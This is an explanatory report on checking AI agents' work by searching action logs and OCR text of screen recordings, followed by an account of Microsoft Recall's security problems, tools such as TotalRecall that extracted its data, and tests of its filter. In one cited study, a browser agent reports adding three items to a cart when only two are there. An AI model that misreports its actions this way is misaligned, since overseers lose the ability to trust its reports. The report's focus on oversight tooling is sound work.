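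All these trials used 2024 previews, and Microsoft has changed the product since. The testers mostly recorded whether a search pleased or disappointed them. Only Novet compared the results with a count of the frames that should have matched. Without that count, a search that finds one of eight matching frames looks like a success.

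## Finding where an agent handled a value, recipient or amount

A reviewer checking the payment to Oduya Print can search the agent's action log and the text of the frames. The log is the better place to start because it is short and contains exactly what the agent typed.

### From the action log to the frame

Suppose a recorder saved a frame every five seconds and the log has these entries:

| Time | Action |
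|---|---|
| 14:31:47 | Click at (512, 304) |
| 14:31:54 | Type "1250.00" |
| 14:32:08 | Click at (702, 655) |

A search of the log for "1250" finds the second entry, but "1,250.00" would find nothing because the agent left out the comma.

The entry gives the time and the string but not the field where it was entered, and the clicks give only positions. Frames from the same half-minute show which field and button the agent used. At 14:31:51 the payment form shows Oduya Print as the payee and an empty amount field. At 14:31:56 the amount field contains 1250.00. At 14:32:06, two seconds before the last click, the frame shows a "Pay now" button where the agent clicked. Some agents work from a reduced copy of the screen, so the reviewer may have to scale the click coordinates to match the frame. For example, a click at (702, 655) in a 1280×720 copy falls at (1404, 1310) in a 2560×1440 frame.

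### Searching the frames

The log search covers only what the agent typed. To find where else the amount appeared, the reviewer searches the on-screen text for "1,250.00" and "1250.00", then for "Oduya Print" and "oduyaprint". Exact strings are safer than a description such as "paying the printer", because the best index that Ko and colleagues tested on an agent's history scored only about 62 out of 100 on questions worded that way.

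It makes sense to search the whole session first, in case the amount turns up somewhere unexpected. If there are too many hits, the reviewer can narrow the search to a few minutes around the log entry, and then to the browser.

An invoice that stays open for five minutes produces 60 hits at this interval, so the reviewer should treat consecutive frames of the same page as one hit. Opening the first and last frames of each run, plus the frame on either side, is usually enough. If the field is empty in the frame before the run, someone typed or pasted the amount, but if the form opened with the amount already there, the website filled it in. The frame after the run shows what happened next, such as a confirmation page, an error message or the same form with a different figure.

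In the invoice example, the two spellings of the amount might lead to five hits:

| Time | What the frame shows | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:11 | Email from Oduya Print asking for 1,250.00 | The request was on the agent's screen | Whether the email was genuine |
| 14:07:31 | Invoice with a total of 1,250.00 | The invoice and the email agree | Whether the agent took the amount from here |
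| 14:32:06 | Payment form with Oduya Print and 1250.00 | The form was ready to send | Whether the agent sent it |
| 14:32:11 | Page headed "Payment sent", with 1,250.00 and Oduya Print | The bank accepted the instruction | Whether the payment failed later |
| 15:40:16 | List of transactions with 1,250.00 to Oduya Print, marked "completed" | The bank recorded the payment | Whether the account belongs to the supplier |

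The first two hits show that the amount was on the screen, but they are only weak evidence that the agent read it. The agent's model may have received a different screenshot, taken a moment earlier or later.

The third hit shows the typed amount. It proves that the agent submitted the form only when combined with the logged click on "Pay now", because an agent that filled in the form and then abandoned it would leave the same frame. The last two hits come from the bank and are the strongest evidence that the payment went through. They don't show whether the saved payee called Oduya Print has the right account number. To check that, the reviewer has to compare the number on the invoice with the one on the confirmation page, if the bank displays it in full.

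### When nothing turns up

If no search finds a payment, the reviewer should record the question as unresolved, since a capture gap or an OCR error could explain the empty result. The agent may also have paid without using the screen, for example by sending a command directly to a payment service.

The next step is to find the period in the timeline when the bank's site was open and read every log entry from it. The bank's statement is better evidence of whether the money left the account, but it wouldn't show how the agent came to send it.

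### An extra zero

Now suppose the agent typed 12500.00 and the bank sent 12,500.00 to Oduya Print. A search for "1,250.00" finds the email and the invoice, which both show the correct amount, but no payment. A reviewer might then conclude that the invoice is unpaid and pay it, adding to the overpayment.

The loose search of the log would find this error only because "12500.00" happens to contain "1250". A search for "1250.00" would miss it, and neither search would find 1520.00 or 125.00.

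Searching for something other than the amount is more reliable. The table shows how well four searches of the on-screen text would find three errors, assuming the recorder and OCR worked perfectly.

| Search | Agent paid 12,500.00 | Agent paid the wrong account | Agent paid twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,250.00" and "1250.00" | Misses the payment | Finds it | Finds both |
| "Oduya Print" | Finds it | Misses it if the name is not displayed | Finds both |
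| "Amount", within the bank's site | Finds it | Finds it | Finds both |
| "Payment sent" | Finds it | Finds it | Finds both |

The last two searches work in every case because they use words the bank displays with any payment, whatever its size or recipient. They give the reviewer a list of every payment in the session to compare with the invoices. Twelve payments for eleven invoices would reveal a duplicate even if every amount looked right.

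Even so, the reviewer has to think of searching for payments, and text search is poor at revealing errors that nobody suspects. If the agent also raised the account's daily transfer limit while it was on the bank's site, the words "daily limit" would be in the index, but nobody would have a reason to search for them.

To find unsuspected errors, someone has to read through what the agent did. For *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs of AI agents on websites and marked the steps a person would need to see to check the agent's answer. A run averaged 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were needed. The rest included loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts. If the same proportion held for a session of a thousand steps, about 250 would matter, and a reviewer who spent five seconds on each would finish in about 20 minutes.

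Choosing those steps is difficult. Zhang and colleagues had a language model pick out the web pages that mattered, and it found 86.3% of the ones people had marked. Their definition would exclude the change to the transfer limit, because a step counted only if it helped explain the agent's final answer. A reviewer looking for side effects needs a different list, such as every site the agent visited and every form it submitted.

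### What each record misses

The log and the on-screen text fail in different situations, as these cases from the payment show:

| What happened | Action log | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent typed the amount | Has the exact string | May contain an OCR error |
| The agent chose a saved payee | May have only a click position | Has the name |
| The bank filled in the amount from a payment link | Has nothing | Has the amount |
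| The bank added a fee of 4.50, making 1,254.50 | Has nothing | Has the new total |
| The form displayed dots in place of an account number | Has the number, if the agent typed it | Has only dots |
| The agent typed a wrong amount and corrected it within a second | Has both amounts | Probably has only the second |

The log records what the agent tried to do, while the screen shows how the website responded. For example, a form set to German number formats may read a full stop as a thousands separator and turn a typed 1250.00 into 125.000,00 (one hundred and twenty-five thousand), even though the log entry looks correct.

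In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant had the agent add a pizza, garlic puffs and fries to a restaurant order. The agent reported in its text record that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two. Searching the text record for "fries" or "garlic puffs" could well have confirmed the participant's mistake, while a frame showing the cart would have corrected it.

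### Lining up the two records

The records are most useful when the reviewer can match each logged action to the frames just before and after it. The log gives the exact string and the time of the click, and the frames show the field, the recipient and the bank's response.

If the agent and the recorder run on different machines, their clocks may differ by a few seconds, and the reviewer has to measure the difference. One way is to find actions that change the whole screen at once, such as switching windows. If the log has a switch at 14:10:02, the frame from 14:10:01 shows the old window and the frame from 14:10:06 shows the new one, then the recorder's clock is between one second behind the log's and four seconds ahead. A second switch, logged at 14:18:19, falls between frames at 14:18:21 and 14:18:26, which puts the recorder two to seven seconds ahead. For both to hold, the recorder must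 be two to four seconds ahead.

If the clocks in the payment example were that far apart, the click on "Pay now" at 14:32:08 would fall between 14:32:10 and 14:32:12 on the recorder's clock, so the frame from 14:32:11 could show the screen before or after the click. Saving a frame with every action avoids this problem.

Once the records are aligned, software could check each typed string against the next frame and flag any that do not match. This would catch the German number format even if nobody suspected it. At an OCR error rate of 2% per character, it would also raise a false alarm for about one correct "1250.00" in eight, which is tolerable for a few dozen payments. It would miss the extra zero, because the log and the screen would both show 12500.00, so catching that error requires comparing the amount with the invoice.

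### Recorders for administrators' sessions

Companies have long had a similar problem with human system administrators, who log in to important servers remotely and can do a lot of damage. Many companies record these sessions so that an auditor can check them later.

One such product is Safeguard for Privileged Sessions, from the security company One Identity. Its recordings can include the picture and the administrator's keystrokes. For sessions with a graphical desktop, the software runs OCR on the screen and stores the text of each screenshot. An auditor can find every session in which a word was on the screen, then search within one recording.

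One Identity's *The search and filter process*, from the manual for version 6.0.1, explains that if the word "root" is on the screen from 00:00:12 to 00:01:45, the auditor gets a single result for that whole period. With the same grouping, a reviewer of the payment to Oduya Print would get one result for the invoice instead of 60.

The same manual describes two limits. The software does not extract text displayed for less than one second, and it applies filters only after cutting the results to the 3,000 highest-ranked. In the manual's example, a search for "root" has 3,100 matches, 50 of them from Telnet, an older type of connection. If those 50 rank lowest, an auditor who filters for Telnet gets an empty list. One Identity advises searching a shorter period to keep the total under 3,000.

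One Identity's *Safeguard Desktop Player User Guide* (2024) describes the program that auditors use to search within a recording. The program highlights the periods when the search words were visible and can display keystrokes, mouse activity and window titles as subtitles. A reviewer of agents needs this kind of record, which matches the text on screen with the input at that moment.

The search matches whole words by default, so in the guide's example a search for "example" does not find "example.com". Likewise, a search for "oduyaprint" would probably not find accounts@oduyaprint.example. An asterisk can stand for any further characters, but not at the start of a search, so the reviewer would have to type "accounts@oduyaprint*". The reviewer can also search for two words within a set distance of each other, such as "Amount" near "1250.00", or search only the window titles.

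By default, One Identity's *Safeguard for Privileged Sessions* uses a faster form of indexing for new connections that covers only commands and window titles, according to the company's setup instructions. In the payment example, an auditor could find the window titled "New payment" but not the amount in it. The product page says auditors can "search for any text typed or seen by the user", but someone has to switch on full OCR in advance. The software cannot go back and index recordings made before the change, so after an incident the auditor would have to watch them.

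Other recorders log particular events instead of all on-screen text. Citrix's *Session Recording*, about remote desktop software, describes a feature that saves the text of pop-up windows, such as password requests. The feature does not monitor pop-ups in web browsers, so it would miss a pop-up warning on a bank's website about an unusual payment.

### Replay on agent platforms

Several companies that offer tools for running AI agents now keep recordings that a reviewer can replay. Some store screenshots, and others store the contents of web pages.

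Microsoft takes the first approach in Copilot Studio, its software for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the replay shows a screenshot for each step, along with the type, position and time of each action. It also lists the websites and desktop applications the agent used and the credentials it used to sign in. This list could help reviewers notice errors they hadn't suspected, since an unfamiliar site would stand out. Reviewers can export the log and search it elsewhere.

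Amazon's cloud division, AWS, takes the second approach for the browser in its agent service, Bedrock AgentCore. AWS says it collects data including clicks, scrolling, form entries, network traffic and changes to each page's structure. According to AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)*, a reviewer moves through a recording by choosing a page or action, or by dragging along a timeline. A separate viewer, described in AWS's *Session replay programmatic examples*, marks clicks and completed forms on the timeline.

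Network traffic could be particularly valuable for finding these details. When an agent clicks "Pay now", the browser sends the bank a request that may contain the amount and account number. If the recording includes the contents of that request, the reviewer can read them without relying on OCR or the agent's log.

The cloud company Cloudflare, the coding-agent project OpenHands (*Browser Session Recording*) and the browser-hosting service Browserless (*Session Replay*) also record web pages instead of pictures, using a free program called rrweb. Because rrweb stores text as characters, a search needs no OCR. A search for "1,250.00" can still fail, for example if the page's code keeps "1,250" and ".00" in separate elements to make the pence smaller.

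Cloudflare warns that its replays hide the contents of all input fields by default, so the typed 1250.00 would not be visible on the payment form. The replay would probably still show the amount on the confirmation page, where it appears as ordinary text. The recordings also omit any part of a page that comes from a different website, such as the payment company's card form that many shops embed. They stop after two hours, and the session in the example is longer than that.

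A browser recording also won't show an invoice that the agent opened in a separate PDF program, but a recording of the whole screen would.

Laminar's *Session replay for browser agents* describes the closest match to the two-record method. Laminar, which makes monitoring tools for AI developers, plays back the browser session in sync with the agent's log of model calls, tool calls and browser actions.

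Neither Microsoft nor AWS lists on-screen text search among these replay features. Reviewers can find an action and look at the screen around it, but to find every screen that displayed 1,250.00, they would probably have to build an index themselves. AWS customers have the recordings to build one from, since these go into their own storage. Copilot Studio's screenshots would need OCR first.

### Does search make reviewers faster?

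No published study appears to have timed people checking an agent's work with and without a text search. The closest studies compare whole interfaces. *AgentGUI* (2026), for instance, measured how quickly and accurately eight people found facts in the records of two agent runs, using a different viewer for each run. Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a search box.

Zhang and colleagues ran a slightly larger test of HANSEL, their tool for checking web agents. HANSEL shows the reviewer working copies of the pages that the agent relied on and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary chat interface with source links for the other four, and could see the agent's list of steps in both interfaces.

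When participants reached the correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. HANSEL made little difference to accuracy. When the agent was wrong, participants reached the correct answer in 19 of 28 attempts with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Without HANSEL, people often checked an answer by repeating the agent's steps in their own browser. This works for the price of a museum ticket, but a reviewer can't check a payment by making it again, so the recording matters more for payments than it did in this test.

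Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the last of their three studies. They gave 12 people eight finished tasks to judge, four of which had wrong answers. For half the tasks, participants used a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one.

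But participants did not spot more of the wrong answers with the new interface. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 with each interface. They were more confident about those mistakes with the new one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a check mark.

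A text search could have a similar effect. Finding "1,250.00" on an invoice and "Oduya Print" on a payment form may feel like confirmation, even if the amount on the form is wrong. In an earlier study by the same researchers, some participants thought searching the agent's record in everyday language would help, but another worried it would add ambiguity.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents mostly by spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. People who work this way would probably welcome a search box. A useful experiment would give them recordings with planted errors, tell them about some of the errors in advance, and measure how many of the remaining errors they found with and without search.

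## Microsoft Recall: the 2024 withdrawal and the rebuilt security

The main objection to Recall in 2024 was that a text index that helps a reviewer find a payment would also help a thief find a password. Microsoft postponed the feature, rebuilt its security and released it eleven months after the announcement.

### From announcement to postponement

When Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, it called the feature optional, but Recall was on by default. Two days later, Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature* that a new PC would start saving frames if its owner clicked past the Recall settings during set-up. Microsoft also warned that Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers. In *Accelerating innovation*, a post for businesses, Microsoft told administrators that they could stop Recall from saving frames and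 promised central filters for applications and websites later.

Regulators reacted within two days. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said it was making enquiries to understand how Microsoft would protect users' privacy. The ICO (2024) added that companies should use only the personal data they need for a specific purpose and should assess the risks before releasing a product. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the European Union, told Meyer that it had contacted the company. Both regulators were seeking information, and neither accused Microsoft of breaking the law.

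According to the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*, Microsoft replied that the data stayed on the PC and that a hacker would have to get hold of the machine, unlock it and sign in.

On 31 May, Kevin Beaumont disputed this in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. Beaumont had run Recall on a PC without the special AI chip and found that it saved the OCR text, unencrypted, in a database file in the user's folder. Programs could read the file without administrator rights, and Beaumont could open it from another account on the same PC. Disk encryption protects a stolen laptop, but once the owner has signed in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malware.

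Beaumont then tried stealing the Recall data with an off-the-shelf infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords and other data for criminals to sell. Microsoft's business security software, Defender for Endpoint, detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the infostealer had already taken the data. This was one test on one PC, and the new Copilot+ PCs had extra hardware protection for passwords and encryption keys. That protection probably would not have helped, because the infostealer only had to read a file that Windows had already decrypted. Beaumont withheld the technical details to give Microsoft time, and advised the company to withdraw Recall, rework it and release it later.

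Within days, the ethical hacker Alexander Hagenah published a tool called TotalRecall, which Help Net Security covered on 5 June in *TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen* (2024). It copied the database and the frames, then searched the text for anything of interest, including words such as "password", as Android Authority reported. According to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool*, Hagenah needed at most two seconds to extract a day's frames.

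Microsoft changed its plans on 7 June, announcing in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that users would have to prove they were present before opening it. Frames would stay encrypted until they did. Microsoft also said it had encrypted the search index. It credited customer feedback and named no critic, but encrypting the index addressed the weakness Beaumont had described a week earlier.

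On 13 June, Microsoft postponed Recall and decided to release it first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. The new PCs went on sale without it on 18 June.

### Why the text made theft easier

Without OCR, malware could still have stolen a folder of screenshots, but the thief would have had far more data to move and look through.

Microsoft estimates that three months of frames take up 25 GB. Uploading them all at 10 megabits per second would take about five and a half hours. At that speed, a thief could have sent about 750 MB, or 3% of the total, in the ten minutes before Defender acted in Beaumont's test.

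The text is much smaller. At the rate Beaumont measured, three months of it would total roughly 1 MB and take about a second to send. A hundred times as much would take a minute and a half.

The thief then has to find something worth selling. Three months of frames from one victim might come to about 42,000 images, which would take a person 23 hours to look through at two seconds each. A program can search the text for "password" in a moment and repeat the search for thousands of victims. Beaumont pointed out that criminals who use infostealers already collect data automatically and resell it in online marketplaces. Recall had also organised the text by application, so a thief could go straight to the text from the victim's email program.

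A thief with only the images could run OCR on them. Apple's software took about a third of a second per frame in the tests by Ko and colleagues, so 42,000 frames would take about four hours. That would be worth doing for one chosen target. For thousands of victims, the thief would also have to upload and store 25 GB from each. Recall ran OCR on the victim's computer, so the thief didn't have to do this work.

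OCR errors matter much less to a thief than to a reviewer. At an error rate of 2% per character, OCR misreads about one ten-character password in five. A reviewer who needs one particular payment may miss it because of a misread character, but a thief with a thousand victims can use the passwords that OCR read correctly.

Beaumont also warned of a danger to people who never use Recall. Insurance staff, for example, have customer records on their screens all day. If criminals stole the text from enough of those PCs, they could assemble a customer database without breaking into the insurer's systems, and the insurer might never find out how. That May, Schneier reproduced a comment whose author made a more general argument. Security experts had assumed that much of what appears on a screen was out of reach because nobody stored it, but Recall would write it to disk.

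### How the rebuilt version works

Microsoft published the new design on 27 September 2024 in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture*. The table compares the original plan with the rebuilt version.

| | Plan in May 2024 | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Saving frames | On unless the user changed the setting | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Opening the archive | Signing in to Windows was enough | Needs a face or fingerprint, with a PIN as a fallback |
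| Text and index | Any program the user ran could read them | Encrypted, with keys that depend on a security chip |
| Passwords and card numbers | Recall saved them | A filter tries to keep them out |
| Getting rid of it | The user could stop saving and delete frames | The user can uninstall it, which deletes all frames |
| Company PCs | On unless an administrator turned it off | Not installed unless an administrator allows it |

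Making Recall opt-in protects people who would not have noticed that it was running. It also gives Microsoft a stronger legal position in Europe, where regulators have generally not accepted automatic opt-in as consent, as Meyer explained. Thieves also have fewer archives to steal. Each person with an account on a shared PC decides separately.

The sign-in check is meant to stop someone who sits down at an unlocked PC from opening the archive. It uses Windows Hello, which signs users in by face, fingerprint or PIN. Recall requires the check when the user opens the archive or changes the settings, and the permission expires after a while. Users must first enrol a face or fingerprint. After that, Recall also accepts a PIN so that a broken sensor doesn't lock them out of their archive, but this weakens the protection against a partner who knows the PIN.

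The encryption is meant to protect against programs that copy the files, as TotalRecall did. Recall encrypts each frame with its own key. Windows protects these keys with the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the PC, and ties them to the owner's Windows Hello identity. Malware that copied the files could not read them, nor could someone using another account on the PC or a thief who removed the drive.

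Recall still has to decrypt the data to search it, and malware might try to read the keys or the text from memory at that point. To prevent this, Recall decrypts the data in an isolated area of memory that Microsoft calls an enclave. The hypervisor, a layer of software underneath Windows, keeps the rest of Windows, including programs with administrator rights, out of the enclave. Windows Central (2024) compared the enclave to a secure virtual machine.

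A search for the pizza recipe now works roughly like this:

1. The owner opens Recall and looks into the camera or touches the fingerprint reader.
2. Windows Hello confirms who it is, which lets the enclave use the keys for a limited time.
3. The owner types "thin crust pizza". Software in the enclave decrypts the index and looks for matches.
4. The enclave releases the matching frames and keeps everything else.
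5. The Recall window, which runs outside the enclave, displays them.

After step 4, the frames are outside the isolated area. Microsoft gives the service that handles them the same protection Windows gives antivirus programs. In 2026 Hagenah published a second tool that extracts data from this rebuilt version, as PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reported.

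Malware could also wait until the owner has signed in and then request everything from the enclave. To counter this, Microsoft limits how quickly requests can arrive and makes the permission expire. It gave no figures for either limit, so it is hard to tell how much malware could collect over time. The enclave also protects the security settings. If malware tampers with them, Recall goes back to its secure defaults.

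The sensitive-information filter reduces the damage if a theft succeeds. It is on by default, runs on the PC, and uses technology from Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software for companies. It looks for passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers, though Microsoft says only that it "helps reduce" the amount of such information in the archive. The filter also makes a reviewer's work harder, because the archive may contain no frame of a payment form that displayed a card number.

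People who do not trust the setting that turns Recall off can uninstall it through the Windows list of optional features. According to Microsoft, this also deletes all saved frames, so nobody who gets into the PC later will find them.

On an organisation's managed PCs, users cannot install Recall until an administrator allows it, and each user then chooses whether to save frames. Microsoft says administrators cannot turn on saving for users or view anyone's frames. These rules are meant to keep confidential data from building up on laptops without the company's knowledge, and to stop managers from using Recall to watch their staff. If an administrator later withdraws permission, Windows deletes the frames already saved.

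The same rules make Recall awkward for reviewing an AI agent. Someone would have to opt in on the account the agent uses and enrol a face or fingerprint there, and the reviewer could not open the frames without that person. In the European Economic Area, users can get around this by exporting their frames in encrypted form and giving other software a code to read them. On a company PC, an administrator has to allow exports and the user has to start them. A reviewer could then build an index suited to searching for exact amounts.

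Microsoft said that its security team had spent months reviewing the design and trying to break into it, and that an outside company had done its own review and tests. Microsoft did not name that company or publish the findings with the design.

### Testing and release

On 1 October 2024, Microsoft said testers with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips would get Recall that month and those with Intel or AMD chips in November (*New experiences coming to Copilot+ PCs and Windows 11*). The first preview arrived in November, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall finally launches for Copilot+ PCs* (2025).

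The general release followed on 25 April 2025, ten months after the original launch date. Microsoft said in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) that it would roll Recall out gradually over the next month, with the European Economic Area to follow later in the year. Microsoft still labelled Recall a preview.

### Microsoft's case

Microsoft argued from the start that Recall solves a common problem. Yusuf Mehdi, the company's head of consumer marketing, told Axios that people would "more or less be able to find" anything they had ever seen or done on their PC (*Microsoft promises AI will give PCs total recall*, 2024).

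At the general release, Microsoft said that Recall could cut the time needed to find and return to a PowerPoint presentation by up to 70%. This is a best case for one task, from tests Microsoft commissioned to compare a pre-release version of Recall with manual searching on a Windows 10 PC. In Hu and Lee's study of people looking for furniture pages, a simple time-lapse of screenshots saved about 37% of the time.

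Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out* describes finding a week-old document easily but says Recall added little, partly because the reporter already saved any web page worth going back to. Beaumont thought Recall would suit busy managers, who are a tiny share of Windows users.

Microsoft's other main argument was that Recall runs entirely on the user's PC. The OCR and search need no internet connection, so no company server holds an archive that Microsoft could read or that hackers could steal from millions of people at once. This is an advantage over Chronicle and Computer History, which rely on OpenAI's servers to write their memories. Jen Caltrider, who leads a privacy team at Mozilla, worried that Microsoft might later use the data for advertising or AI training. Microsoft has since promised that any future sharing would need "fully informed explicit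 action by the user".

Microsoft also stressed that users can pause Recall, filter what it saves and delete frames at any time. The rebuilt version gives users more control than the original plan did, but other people whose words and faces appear on the screen have none of these controls.

### The critics' case

Someone who sends a message to a Recall user can't control whether Recall saves it. Beaumont found that the 2024 version kept messages in its database even after someone deleted them in the messaging app or they disappeared automatically. Daniel Tozer, a data and privacy expert at the law firm Keystone Law, asked how consent would work for people who appear on a video call. The protections in the rebuilt version don't resolve this. Opt-in requires only the PC owner's consent, and the filter is designed to detect things like card numbers, so Recall would still save an ordinary private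 conversation.

This was the background to Signal's decision to block Recall in May 2025, which Schneier reported. Schneier also reproduced a comment from a year earlier criticizing Recall's exception for copy-protected content. The commenter argued that Microsoft's engineers understood the risk of recording everything but chose to protect companies before people.

Critics also worried about abusive partners, who may share the PC or know its password. When Microsoft said an attacker would need physical access, the security expert Eva Galperin replied, "I've got some news for Microsoft about how domestic abuse works." Caltrider advised against using a PC with Recall to look up a domestic violence shelter, a reproductive health clinic or an immigration lawyer. Windows Hello now makes it harder for a partner to secretly look through the archive, but it doesn't help someone whose partner forces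 them to unlock it. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, told the BBC that people might avoid certain websites and documents if they knew the PC was taking screenshots.

Security specialists disagreed about how Recall would affect investigations of break-ins, though both views could be true of the same PC. Another comment in Schneier's collection argued that investigators could no longer work out which data an intruder might have seen, because anything ever displayed on the PC could be in the archive. Stanford and colleagues, however, found that Recall could preserve the commands an intruder typed and the results.

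Finally, critics worried about lawyers. One comment warned company managers that opponents in a lawsuit would ask for the Recall data and demand that the company keep Recall running. Caltrider also raised court orders. The new encryption doesn't prevent this, because a court can order the owner to open the archive. Deleting frames early would leave less to hand over, but a company required to preserve evidence may not be allowed to delete them. A company that records its AI agents so that reviewers can check them should expect the same requests.

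## What Recall and similar tools still expose

The rebuilt Recall uses a filter to keep secrets out of the archive and encryption to stop thieves from reading the rest. Testers have since found that the filter misses many secrets and that a thief can get around the encryption without breaking it.

### What the filter lets through

The journalist Avram Piltch has published two tests of the sensitive-information filter. He ran the first on a preview build in December 2024 for Tom's Hardware (*Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*) and the second in August 2025 for The Register, after the general release. The table combines the December results with the August ones, as reported in PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*, The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* and a summary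 by It's FOSS.

| On the screen | Test | What Recall did |
|---|---|---|
| Notepad window with a password, and a card number next to "Capital One Visa" | 2024 | Saved it |
| Loan application in PDF with a Social Security number and date of birth | 2024 | Saved it |
| Piltch's own web form asking for a credit card number | 2024 | Saved it |
| Payment pages of two online shops | 2024 | Left out the card details |
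| Card form on Microsoft's shopping site | 2025 | Left out the card details |
| Chrome's password manager | 2025 | Left it out |
| Text file with labelled usernames and passwords | 2025 | Left it out |
| Text file with unlabelled usernames and passwords | 2025 | Saved it |
| Bank's routing and account numbers | 2025 | Left them out |
| Bank's home page, balance and deposits | 2025 | Saved them |

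In the August test, the filter also caught most Social Security numbers, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers*.

Piltch chose these cases to probe the filter, so they don't give an error rate, but they do suggest where it fails. Recall handled familiar checkout pages well but ordinary documents badly. PC Gamer reported that in August the filter usually worked when a word such as "password" or "pay" was on the screen and often failed otherwise. Even a clear label didn't always work in 2024, when the filter missed Piltch's own form, which asked for a card number in plain English.

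Software has difficulty recognizing sensitive information without labels. A card number contains a check digit, which rules out nine in ten random strings of digits. But a Social Security number is just nine digits, as an order number may be, and a password can be almost anything. Discarding every frame that contains a nine-digit number would leave many gaps in the history.

Users can catch some of what the filter misses by listing websites to exclude. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, adding a bank's main address also covers related ones, such as a separate address for the account pages. This works in Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome, but not in other browsers built on the same code as Chrome. Excluding websites doesn't protect a password in a text file, unless the user also excludes the text editor.

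In both tests Piltch also opened the archive from another computer. In December this took only a four-digit PIN and TeamViewer, a common remote-access program. Phone scammers who pose as technical support already talk people into installing such programs, and a victim who also gave away the PIN would give them access to months of screenshots.

### TotalRecall Reloaded

TotalRecall Reloaded, Alexander Hagenah's second tool, collects the data after Recall has decrypted it. Once the owner has signed in, text and frames pass to the program that draws the Recall timeline. That program has much weaker protection than the enclave, and other programs running under the same user account can get the data from it. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reported that the tool needs no administrator rights and waits in the background until the owner opens Recall. It can take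 everything Recall has saved, including frames the owner never opened.

Hagenah did not attack the encryption and called the enclave "rock solid". Without any sign-in, however, the tool can fetch the latest frames and some details about the database, and delete the entire archive. Deletion could hamper an investigation, as iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* pointed out.

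Hagenah released the tool in April 2026, though some accounts date it to March. Hagenah had privately reported the weakness to Microsoft on 6 March, with the source code, and published the tool after Microsoft closed the case on 3 April.

Kevin Beaumont separately tested the current version of Recall and reached a similar conclusion on 11 March, before the tool was public. CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) quotes him as saying that an ordinary program could read the database and that no security software raised an alert. In his 2024 test, Defender had noticed the infostealer, but too late.

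It is unclear whether criminals are using the method. GeekWire's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026) said they had already written malware for it, but named no case. Hagenah told CSO Online that targeted surveillance was realistic, and that publishing the code would give security companies time to build detection before attackers caught up.

### Is it a vulnerability?

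David Weston, Microsoft's vice president for security, said in a statement reprinted by PC Gamer that the tool's access was "consistent with intended protections" and crossed no security boundary. He also pointed to Recall's time and rate limits. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that Microsoft takes this position because Windows deliberately lets one program interact with another, which is also how antivirus software works. In this view, any program that runs under the owner's account acts for the owner.

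In reply, Hagenah cites Microsoft's own description of the design. Microsoft wrote in September 2024 that it restricts attempts by hidden malware to "ride along" when the user signs in, and Hagenah says that TotalRecall Reloaded rides along in exactly this way. Microsoft's wording claims to restrict such attacks, not to prevent them, but the tool extracted the whole archive, so the time and rate limits did not restrict it much. Windows Central also reported that access can continue long after the user has stopped using Recall, which is hard to reconcile with a permission that is supposed to be short.

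Once malware infects someone's account, it can read their documents and take its own screenshots even without Recall. Recall also exposes what was on screen in the months before the infection, including messages and pages that no longer exist anywhere else on the PC. This is the best reason for holding Recall to a stricter standard than an ordinary program.

A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy* anticipated the problem in 2024, arguing that encrypting files on disk would help little if a program could query the data from within the user's session.

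The new design still makes theft harder. In 2024, malware could copy the archive at any moment. Now it has to be running when the owner signs in to Recall. If an infostealer runs for ten minutes of an eight-hour day and the owner opens Recall once that day, there is about a 2% chance that the two overlap. Theft becomes more likely if the malware stays on the PC for weeks, or if it triggers the real Windows sign-in prompt itself, as Tech Brew says it can, and the owner approves it without thinking.

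Microsoft does not count this as a vulnerability, so it has no obligation to patch it, and Tech Brew expects no fix. Hagenah told CSO Online that Microsoft could partly fix it fairly simply, by preventing other programs from interfering with the one that draws the timeline. A lasting fix would take more work, because Recall would have to draw the images without letting the raw data out of the protected area. Until then, owners should assume that malware in their account can read the archive once they have opened it.

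### Apps and institutions that refuse

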